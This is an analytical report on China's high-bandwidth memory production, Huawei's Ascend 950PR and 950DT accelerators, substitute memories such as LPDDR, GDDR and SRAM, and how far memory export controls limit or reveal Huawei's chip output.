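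On the other hand, restrictions may push Chinese companies to replace foreign suppliers sooner. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese accelerator makers would still choose foreign HBM3 over CXMT's if they could get it. The American ban therefore gives CXMT customers it could not have won on quality or price. Reuters' sources said CXMT was going ahead despite low yields because those customers could not find enough memory elsewhere. Khawaja says government mandates to buy Chinese, and companies' wish to guard against supply risks, are also helping Chinese memory makers in ordinary DRAM. The American decision to allow H200 sales to China rested on similar reasoning.

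The timing doesn't show whether export controls slowed CXMT or spurred it on. According to Reuters' sources, CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so the work may have started before the December rule, though Chinese companies had long expected one. Patel and colleagues think China would have sought independence anyway, and they compare its chip policy with its exclusion of Google in the 2010s. CXMT's lag behind the leaders has shrunk. It was making HBM2 about eight or nine years after the South Koreans, and it started making HBM3E about three years after that generation appeared. But it made that HBM3E in small quantities and at a poor yield, and the lag could have shrunk this much even if the controls had slowed the company down.

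The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling memory to China lets CXMT charge more and guarantees it customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits what it can make. The United States has applied the memory ban to all three big suppliers but left large gaps in the controls on machines, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to build HBM lines and can buy much of the equipment abroad. An agreement that supplied foreign memory to inspected Chinese accelerator makers would reduce this incentive, as long as CXMT's customers expected the supply to last.

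AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT has enough machines to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 but will then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. If CXMT's output and yields keep rising after that, either Japanese exporters or Chinese toolmakers will have supplied the machines it lacked, and the export controls will have delayed it only briefly.

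## Accelerators built without high-bandwidth memory

A chip designer who cannot get enough HBM, foreign or Chinese, can use LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones; GDDR, the memory in graphics cards; or SRAM, a small, very fast memory built into the logic die. A maker can also bond DRAM directly onto the logic die. The main example so far is Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026.

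### Two versions of the Ascend 950PR

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech given a few months before the launch, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen said the 950PR was for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT was for decode and training. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's faster memory HiZQ 2.0.

Published figures for the 950PR's memory capacity differ because Huawei sells two versions. According to *Ascend 910*, a reference page that summarises Huawei's white paper, the larger has 32 working cores, 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and the smaller has 28 cores, 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* (2025) gives 128 GB, as Huawei did at the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives 112 GB for the first card to use the chip.

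According to the white paper, the 950PR and 950DT also differ in more than memory. The best 950DT has 36 working cores and does 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the two 950PR versions do 919 and 804 trillion. Huawei probably sorts its dies and keeps many of the best for the 950DT. At those speeds, a 950PR counts as 0.46 or 0.41 of an H100, slightly less than the 0.5 estimated from the shared design.

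Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's Atlas 350 card at about $16,000 but treats the price as uncertain. If it is right, the card's cheaper memory lets it provide 50 billion operations a second per dollar, compared with 28 billion for a 950DT at its reported price of $37,000. The Atlas 350 provides slightly less bandwidth per dollar, 88 MB/s compared with 108 MB/s.

### Is HiBL high-bandwidth memory?

Xu described HiBL as a "proprietary, low-cost HBM" that is more cost-effective than HBM3E. Most of the trade press has repeated the label, though Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* calls the memory "HBM-like". TrendForce points out that Huawei has not said where or how the memory is made.

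Epoch AI infers that the memory in Huawei's 950PR is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. A purported picture of the chip shows two logic dies with large modules above and below them, too far away to be HBM. The 950PR was in mass production early in 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Its memory also has the same capacity as the 910C's but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei, which has little reason to follow an industry standard for a chip with a single memory supplier.

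The two versions of the chip also suggest that its memory isn't made of standard HBM stacks. The smaller has exactly an eighth less capacity and bandwidth, as if Huawei had switched off one of eight units that each hold 16 GB and move 200 GB/s. Even an HBM2 stack, a design from 2016, can move up to 307 GB/s. With LPDDR5X at a common speed of 8.5 Gb/s per pin, a unit would need only about 190 data pins, far fewer than the 1,024 of a standard HBM stack. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Huawei could have slowed down real stacks or disabled some of their channels.

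The stronger argument against Huawei's description of HiBL as HBM is the number of wafers it would require. At 128 GB each, 750,000 accelerators hold as much memory as 6 million 16 GB stacks. CXMT would have needed about 540,000 HBM wafers to make them at a 20 per cent yield, or 154,000 at SK hynix's 70 per cent. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the beginning of the year and would reach 30,000 at the end. HiBL cannot be ordinary HBM unless an unreported factory is making HBM for Huawei or Huawei shipped far fewer chips than planned.

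Huawei also uses the term HBM for designs that depart from the standard. In February 2027 it will present its own HBM, with a 4,096-bit interface twice as wide as HBM4's, at a chip conference in San Francisco. UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface* adds that nobody outside the company knows how far development has got or whether Huawei can make the memory economically. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), the design joins five whole wafers by hybrid bonding.

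A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot discard bad dies before stacking them. If 85 per cent of the dies on each of five wafers work, 44 per cent (0.85⁵) of the stacks will work. If 35 per cent of the dies work, as SemiAnalysis assumed for CXMT's HBM dies, about 0.5 per cent of the stacks will. This design was therefore unlikely to be in mass production in early 2026.

The dispute affects what an inspector should conclude from the 950PR. If HiBL were true HBM, China would be making many times more of it than any forecaster believes, and refusing to sell Huawei foreign HBM would have little effect. If it is closer to LPDDR, Huawei has built a large number of accelerators that would not appear in any count of HBM. A teardown that examined the memory dies and their connections could show which it is.

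### What the slower memory costs in prefill and decode

On the model with 70 billion one-byte weights used in earlier examples, prefill for a 10,000-token prompt takes 1,400 trillion operations, which the full 950PR could do in 1.5 seconds and the best 950DT in 1.4. Decoding a 1,000-token answer for a single user then takes at least 44 seconds on the 950PR and at least 17.5 on the 950DT, so nearly all of the 950PR's disadvantage is in decode.

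An operator with both chips can process the prompt on a 950PR, then pass the intermediate results to a 950DT, which generates the answer. The user waits about as long as if a 950DT had done everything, but the 950DT is free for other work while the 950PR handles the next prompt. A limited supply of HBM can therefore serve more requests.

The gain depends on how the operator runs the service. With 16 users sharing each read of the weights, a 950DT spends about 1.6 seconds on each 1,000-token answer, roughly the same as on the prompt. Moving prefill to 950PRs would let it serve about 1.85 times as many requests. DeepSeek's 2025 overview of its V3 and R1 service gives daily traffic and speeds that imply about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, a much more even split than the ten to one that Davies and colleagues report. At DeepSeek's ratio, moving prefill elsewhere would free about two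 servers in five. Xu expects prompts to grow as AI agents become more common, which would favour the 950PR.

Huawei planned many more 950PRs than 950DTs for 2026. Some 950PRs will run recommendation systems, but if Huawei's customers mainly want chatbots and agents, many will probably also have to do decode, which they do more slowly than 950DTs.

### LPDDR and GDDR7

Huawei used LPDDR in accelerators before the 950PR. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide* describes a card with two processors, up to 96 GB of LPDDR4X and 408 GB/s of total bandwidth. That is enough for small models and video analysis, but a model with 70 GB of weights could generate at most about six tokens a second on it. Tom's Hardware gives a newer example, the AX8860P from the Chinese chip designer Axera, which uses LPDDR5X to run AI models.

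LPDDR pins are slower than those on the fastest kinds of memory, so designers who want more bandwidth add pins. Phones typically use 64 pins. Lexar (2026) advertises an LPDDR5X package with 256, and claims about 40 per cent of the bandwidth of data-centre HBM at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. These figures come from a sales brochure, but the bandwidth claim is plausible for older HBM. At 10.7 Gb/s, the top speed of CXMT's LPDDR5X, 256 pins move 341 GB/s, which is 42 per cent of an HBM3 stack's bandwidth and 17 per cent of an HBM4 stack's.

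GDDR gets its bandwidth from fast pins instead. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 moves 1.6 TB/s through 512 pins running at about 25 Gb/s each, roughly four times the speed of an HBM3 pin. Its 96 GB of GDDR7 sits on an ordinary circuit board around the processor, so the maker needs no interposer for the memory. Epoch AI notes that the card closely resembles the 950PR, with the same bandwidth and the same 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Epoch AI also suspects that American AI companies already use the card for prefill. Nvidia also announced Rubin CPX, a dedicated prefill accelerator with GDDR. In *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, Convequity expected it in late 2026.

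The table compares these products with the 950DT. The last column shows the maximum tokens per second the memory allows for one user of a model with 70 GB of weights, ignoring caches.

| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 300I Duo | LPDDR4X | 96 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Atlas 350 (smaller 950PR) | HiBL 1.0 | 112 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Ascend 950PR, full version | HiBL 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 23 |
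| RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.6 | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 57 |

For an uncertified maker in China, GDDR is harder to get than LPDDR. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT lists no GDDR among its products, while the three big suppliers of HBM also make GDDR7. Governments that could enforce an HBM rule on those companies could in principle enforce a GDDR rule too. But gaming cards use the same chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from accelerators like the RTX Pro 6000 would need about 1.9 million GB, as much as 60,000 gaming cards with 32 GB each.

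### SRAM on the logic die

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, avoid external memory for inference by keeping the weights in SRAM on the logic die. Groq's first accelerator has 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, 20 times that of a 950DT. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM and a claimed bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. At these bandwidths, memory no longer limits decode, and both companies market their machines mainly on how fast they generate text.

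The main weakness of SRAM is capacity. Holding one copy of a medium-sized model with 70 GB of weights takes 305 Groq chips or two Cerebras wafers. In TSMC's 7 nm process, a single SRAM bit takes about 0.027 square microns, so 70 GB would cover about 15,000 mm² before any wiring or arithmetic circuits. That is as much silicon as the logic dies of 19 Ascend 950s.

Large chips also have defects, but Cerebras designs its wafers to route around faulty cores, so a foundry with a poor defect rate could in principle make usable chips the same way. Groq's first chip used a 14 nm process, well behind SMIC's best. SRAM accelerators don't need a memory company, so no control on memory would catch those made in an uncertified fab. However, the fab would have to use many more wafers for each unit of useful work.

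SRAM machines can also train models. In 2023 Cerebras used 16 of its wafer-scale systems to train a family of models with up to 13 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. These systems keep the weights in ordinary external memory and stream them onto the wafer as needed.

### DRAM bonded onto the logic die

Data normally enters a logic die along its edges, next to the HBM. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than the room for data connections. DRAM bonded to the face of the die can connect across the whole surface. Epoch AI describes this as a central attraction of 3D stacking for Huawei, which plans to start stacking the logic in its Ascend chips in 2030. Tom's Hardware names PieceMakers as a company already pursuing DRAM bonded to the processor.

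The method limits capacity because each layer of DRAM can be no larger than the logic beneath it. An HBM4-sized die of 141 mm² holds about 3 GB, so a layer covering the 950's 800 mm² of logic would hold about 17 GB. Matching the 950PR's 128 GB would take eight layers. Each extra layer lowers the yield and traps more heat from a processor that draws hundreds of watts. A design with one or two layers would therefore have very fast memory but little of it, a less extreme version of SRAM's trade-off. It would suit small models or serve as a cache for the most heavily used data.

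An uncertified maker could not buy this memory off the shelf, because the pads on the DRAM have to line up with the pads on one particular logic die. Any supplier asked for such a wafer would therefore learn what it was for. A foreign supplier might then refuse, but a Chinese one would have no reason to. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its flash memory, and American export controls do not cover most hybrid bonding machines.

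### Linking many slower chips

Five 950PRs have the same total bandwidth as two 950DTs, but whether an operator can use that combined bandwidth depends on the links between the chips. The Atlas 350 has connectors that join up to four cards, with 318 GB/s at each card, counting both directions. If four cards each hold a quarter of the 70 GB model, each reads 17.5 GB per token. That takes 12.5 milliseconds and allows 80 tokens a second, which is more than one 950DT allows.

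The cards have to exchange results as they run. An 80-layer model with two exchanges per layer needs 160 of them per token. Xu claims a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets of Huawei's largest systems. At that speed, the exchanges would add only about a third of a millisecond per token. Real software adds more delay, but the main drawback is the extra hardware. The four cards together contain eight logic dies, compared with two in the 950DT, and each card draws up to 600 watts.

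Larger systems are harder to build. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects every pair of its 384 Ascend 910Cs at full speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's next system, with 8,192 chips, cannot do this, so traffic between distant chips shares lines that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network fairly well, because spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip less data to read, and Huawei says that 96 per cent of the messages are only two bytes long. Epoch AI considers the results from real services too limited to show that large systems make up for weak chips. The 8,192-chip system uses the 950DT, but *Ascend 910* reports that the 960PR, the 950PR's successor, can link up to 4,096 processors and is due in the third quarter of 2027.

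Training on ordinary text depends much less on memory bandwidth. A chip that uses each two-byte weight on 4,000 tokens before fetching it again does about 4,000 operations per byte. That is 13 times the 304 operations per byte at which the 950PR's 16-bit arithmetic, rather than its memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. Moving intermediate results to and from memory also uses bandwidth, so the real margin is smaller.

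The closest published test used older chips. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei reported training a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, which matches the 910B. Tom's Hardware lists the 910C at 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A 910B is essentially half a 910C, so it has about 1.6 TB/s and 400 trillion operations a second, which is the same bandwidth as the 950PR and slightly less arithmetic. If that bandwidth was enough to train a model with 135 billion weights on 910Bs, it should be enough on 950PRs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a later Huawei paper, reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed.

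These are Huawei's accounts of its own hardware. DeepSeek had a worse experience when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites the episode as evidence that Huawei's software is immature. Slow memory is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the Ascend chips available then used HBM. A developer using 950PRs would face the same software problems.

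Xu's choice of the 950DT for training suggests that Huawei expects faster memory to help. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning involves a lot of decode, which a cluster of 950PRs would do at about 40 per cent of the speed of the same number of 950DTs. A developer could train a large model on the slower chips but would need more of them or more time, and the difference would grow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the work.

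### Why ordinary memory is hard to ration

The American rule applies to memory that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The table shows how small each substitute would have to be for the rule to cover it.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area below which the HBM rule applies (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X package with 64 pins at 10.7 Gb/s | 85 | 43 |
| LPDDR5X package with 256 pins at 10.7 Gb/s | 341 | 171 |
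| GDDR7 package with 32 pins at 32 Gb/s | 128 | 64 |
| All the memory in a full 950PR | 1,600 | 800 |
| DRAM bonded over the 950's logic, at 4 TB/s | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A GDDR7 package measures about 12 by 14 mm, or 168 mm², so its density is about 0.8, which is below the rule's threshold. Phone memory is also well below it. The wide LPDDR5X package is closer, and would count as HBM if it were smaller than about 13 mm on each side. The 950PR's memory would be exempt if its modules together covered more area than the chip's two logic dies. The modules look large in the picture, but Huawei has not published their size.

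Bonded DRAM would easily exceed the threshold, at about 5 GB/s per mm² in the example. But once a manufacturer joins it to a processor, the accelerator entries apply instead, and they depend on arithmetic speed. SRAM is not DRAM and is part of the logic die, so the HBM entry does not cover it, however fast it is.

A regulator could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover the ordinary memory used in phones, laptops and cars. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 21,500 full-version 950PRs, which together hold 2.8 million GB of memory. About 230,000 phones with 12 GB each hold the same amount. If the world makes a billion phones a year, suppliers produce that much phone memory in about two hours.

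Counting phone memory would not work either, because nobody could account for it to within one per cent. One per cent of the memory in a billion such phones is 120 million GB, enough for more than 40 of these clusters. Phone memory passes through distributors, repair shops and thousands of device makers, and no electronic register links a memory chip to the phone it went into. CXMT also makes large amounts of LPDDR, and according to Tom's Hardware it already mass-produces the next generation, LPDDR6, for the phone maker Xiaomi.

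Inspectors might do better to look for unusual parts. A 256-pin LPDDR package has little use in a phone, so its sales would be easier to follow, and HiBL may be a custom design with a single customer. An uncertified maker could avoid these checks by using ordinary 64-pin packages, about 19 of which would match the 950PR's bandwidth at LPDDR5X's top speed. The circuit board would be more crowded, but the memory order would look like a phone maker's.

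### How much performance the substitutes give up

A defender of the backstop could reply that this matters little if accelerators without HBM are poor enough. There is good evidence that buyers value HBM highly. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for it on the grey market, and Huawei reserves its scarce supply for the 950DT. Epoch AI also sees no sign in the memory specifications of Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company plans to rely on slower memory more widely. The Ascend 960, due in early 2027, is supposed to have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell*.

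In the earlier example, 1,000 wafers from an uncertified fab yielded enough logic dies for 24,000 accelerators. With HBM, the maker could build 24,000 950DTs with a combined bandwidth of 96,000 TB/s. Without it, the maker could build 24,000 950PRs with a combined bandwidth of 38,400 TB/s. Matching the 950DTs' bandwidth would take 60,000 950PRs, which require 2,500 wafers. By this rough measure, denying HBM cuts the text that the fab's output can generate by about 60 per cent. Generating the same amount of text would take two and a half times as many logic dies, which is a significant penalty while SMIC's capacity is scarce.

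The same dies can do the same number of operations per second with or without HBM, so denying HBM does little to slow prefill or a model's initial training on text. If an agreement aimed mainly to prevent large training runs, its memory control would be weakest at that initial stage. Denial would do more to slow reinforcement learning and any plan to run very many copies of a finished model. If governments feared those uses, the backstop would keep most of its value as a means of denial for as long as Chinese factories could not supply enough HBM of their own.

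Accelerators built without HBM weaken detection more, because detection does not depend on how well they perform. A gap in the HBM accounts reveals hidden accelerators only if they contain HBM, so a cluster of 950PRs would leave no gap.

The performance penalty may also shrink. LPDDR is getting faster, and a maker denied HBM can spend the savings on more chips. Epoch AI adds that new kinds of model or inference software could reduce the need for bandwidth. It notes that such advances would also help Nvidia's customers, which matters in a race between companies. An inspector looking for a forbidden cluster, however, cares about what the cluster can do, not how it compares with the systems of Nvidia's customers.

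## What happened to Huawei's output once memory was controlled

Huawei's Ascend line is the only real test so far of whether memory controls can limit accelerators whose logic dies come from a fab outside allied control. But in the first year after the American rule of December 2024, Huawei still had large stocks of foreign memory and logic dies.

### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei obtained most of its early Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI names one of them, Sophgo, and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers this way. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count more than 2.9 million. CSIS also reported that Huawei had enough HBM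 for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

Even CSIS's lower count of TSMC dies would cover most of what Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made about 450,000 Ascend 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, then 152,000 and 653,000 in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares these estimates with others. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so these accelerators contain about 2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei used about 2.5 million. TSMC's dies would have been enough on SemiAnalysis's count, with 400,000 to spare, but on CSIS's count SMIC had to supply 500,000.

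In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Output in those two years is therefore weak evidence of what an uncertified fab can produce, since most of the logic came from a foundry that a certification mandate would bind.

Huawei has depended much more on SMIC since then. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also say Huawei is building its own fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to multiply its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity by five in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting point of 20,000. Phone processors compete for the same wafers, and their smaller dies are more profitable.

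### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon have enough capacity and that HBM had become the tighter limit. They expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascends that year, and calculated that it could have made 1.175 million with enough HBM for all its logic dies. For 2026 they forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Huawei could have made more than 5 million with HBM for every die.

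Five million is an upper limit. A 300 mm wafer fits about 80 dies of the 910C's size. The financial firm Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), or 24 working dies per wafer. If one package in five failed, 5 million 910Cs, with two dies each, would take 12.5 million dies, or about 43,000 wafers a month for a year. That is nearly three-quarters of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected in 2026 and more than twice the 20,000 wafers a month implied by Tom's Hardware.

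In Patel and colleagues' baseline, SMIC gives Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month. Even without defects, that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of this size, not the millions a month they describe. At a 30 per cent yield, this supply would give about 5.8 million working dies a year, enough for 2.3 million 910Cs after packaging losses.

The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 has the opposite problem because it leaves out smuggled memory and assumes Huawei would have used up its foreign stacks by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues also dismissed GDDR and LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

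### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. It built the 2026 figure from four sources of memory. Each row's share and H100-equivalents in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's unit counts and the chips' specifications.

| Accelerator and memory | Units | Share of units | H100-equivalents | Share of memory bandwidth |
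|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, without standard HBM | 750,000 | 50% | 375,000 | 31% |
| 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 29% | 345,000 | 36% |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 120,000 | 25% |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 8% |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 100% | 880,000 | 100% |

Only 750,000 of the 2026 accelerators have standard HBM, slightly fewer than the 800,000 made in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore roughly right that HBM was a limit, but they did not expect Huawei to double its output by building an equal number of accelerators with slower memory.

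Total computing power also grew. You et al. estimate Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 880,000, about two-thirds higher. The average Ascend chip got weaker, falling from about 0.66 to 0.59 of an H100, and its memory bandwidth fell from about 2.8 to 2.6 TB/s. Bandwidth would have fallen further without the foreign memory stacks.

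If Huawei had used no foreign HBM in 2026, it would have made 990,000 accelerators worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less computing power than in 2025.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is about 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. McGuire had modelled Huawei making 1 million and 2 million chips in 2026, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate, and got shares of under 3 per cent and about 4 per cent.

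These comparisons use peak speeds, which overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as the H100, whereas its specifications suggest about 80 per cent.

### How much of this was due to the memory control

Huawei kept producing accelerators after the memory control, but the control's effect on output is hard to measure because Huawei may also have been short of logic dies. If HBM were the only shortage, Huawei could make as many 950PRs as its customers wanted. Yet Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei's target of 750,000 would fall short of demand. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The shortage could be in logic dies, packaging or ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

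A rough calculation shows why SMIC's capacity matters here. At the yields used above for the 910C and earlier for the 950, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators would require about 8,300 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies. That is 14 per cent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected, which would leave plenty to spare. If capacity were only 20,000 wafers a month, the share would be about 40 per cent, and phone processors and other companies' accelerators could easily use up the rest.

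*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that SMIC is running close to full capacity. Zhao Haijun, one of SMIC's chief executives, expects a severe shortage of capacity across the industry in 2027. These statements cover all of SMIC's products, so they don't show how much spare capacity its most advanced lines have.

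McGuire sees the 950's lower computing power compared with the 910C as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make high-performing chips. A memory shortage would not explain the drop, because the 950PR and 950DT have the same logic design. The drop fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei chose smaller dies to raise SMIC's yield. The memory control can therefore explain the 950PR's low bandwidth but probably not its lower computing power.

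The control's effect on Huawei's output depends on whether processor dies or HBM was scarcer. If SMIC had 20,000 wafers a month available for Ascend, foreign HBM would have let Huawei make the 2.3 million 910Cs calculated above. Those equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's estimate.

If Huawei had no spare logic dies, more HBM would not have let it make more accelerators, but it could have fitted the dies in its 750,000 950PRs with HBM and sold them as 950DTs. This would have raised the total bandwidth of its 2026 output from about 3.9 to 5.7 million TB/s, so the control reduced that bandwidth by almost a third. The true loss would be smaller, since Huawei would probably have made some cheaper prefill chips anyway.

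The worldwide HBM shortage would also have held Huawei back without any export rule. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of world output. The Chinese supply is enough for 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 23 million GB, so world output is about 3.2 billion GB of usable memory. Five million 910Cs would take a fifth of that, a share Huawei could hardly have bought in a shortage. The 2.3 million 910Cs would take about 9 per cent, and turning every 950PR into a 96 GB 950DT would take only 2 per cent.

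The shortage also makes prices hard to interpret. The Standard reports that the price of a 950DT rose 20 to 50 per cent in two months. The 910C, which mostly uses old memory, rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Part of the increase comes from the premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled HBM, but memory has become expensive for everyone. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of its next flagship because of cost and limited supply.

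Tom's Hardware attributes much of the rise in demand for Huawei's chips to DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, which DeepSeek optimised for Ascend. Chinese companies also had trouble buying Nvidia's accelerators. Controls on finished accelerators may therefore have helped Huawei sell more chips while the memory control made them harder to build.

The stockpile delayed the effect of the memory control by at least a year. Huawei's output rose by about 60 per cent in 2025, from 507,000 to 805,000 units by SemiAnalysis's count, even though the rule was in force all year. More than a quarter of the accelerators in the 2026 estimate still use foreign stacks, so output will not depend mainly on Chinese and newly smuggled memory until 2027 at the earliest.

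### Estimating hidden output from memory

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, Bernstein and Mizuho 700,000, and SemiAnalysis 805,000. You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Outsiders can estimate Huawei's total output without its cooperation by extending Epoch AI's stockpile calculation to every source of memory. The result is an upper limit, because a shortage of logic dies or packaging could keep production below it. In 2025 memory was a tighter limit than logic. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but that Huawei had too little HBM to finish them all.

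The method covers only half of the accelerators in the 2026 estimate. The other half are 950PRs, for which Epoch AI used the target of 750,000 reported by Tom's Hardware, judging that CXMT made enough LPDDR to support it. The estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this only weakly confirms it, because the 950PR figure also comes from Huawei's reported plans.

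Sales revenue is a more independent check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on the orders it had by May. At the start of the year a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan, according to The Standard, well below the $16,000 Tom's Hardware gave for the Atlas 350. At The Standard's prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about 84 billion yuan, or $12.4 billion. That roughly matches Huawei's expected revenue without counting the 320,000 950DTs, which would add more than $6 billion even at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes.

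Large customers may pay less than these prices, and more orders may have arrived after May. But the gap could also mean that Huawei will sell few 950DTs in 2026. It planned to release them only in the fourth quarter, and Chinese factories had probably not made enough HBM in time. Without the 240,000 accelerators that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei would make 1.26 million, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

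Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own HBM. If they do, the method will become less reliable, because an analyst who tracked only Huawei's purchases would miss those stacks.

A memory-based estimate is accurate enough to show that Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's, but not to find a hidden cluster. If Nvidia's output is 23 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's upper limit for Huawei, 6 per cent of Nvidia's output, is about 1.4 million. That is 500,000 more than the central estimate, enough for 50 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.
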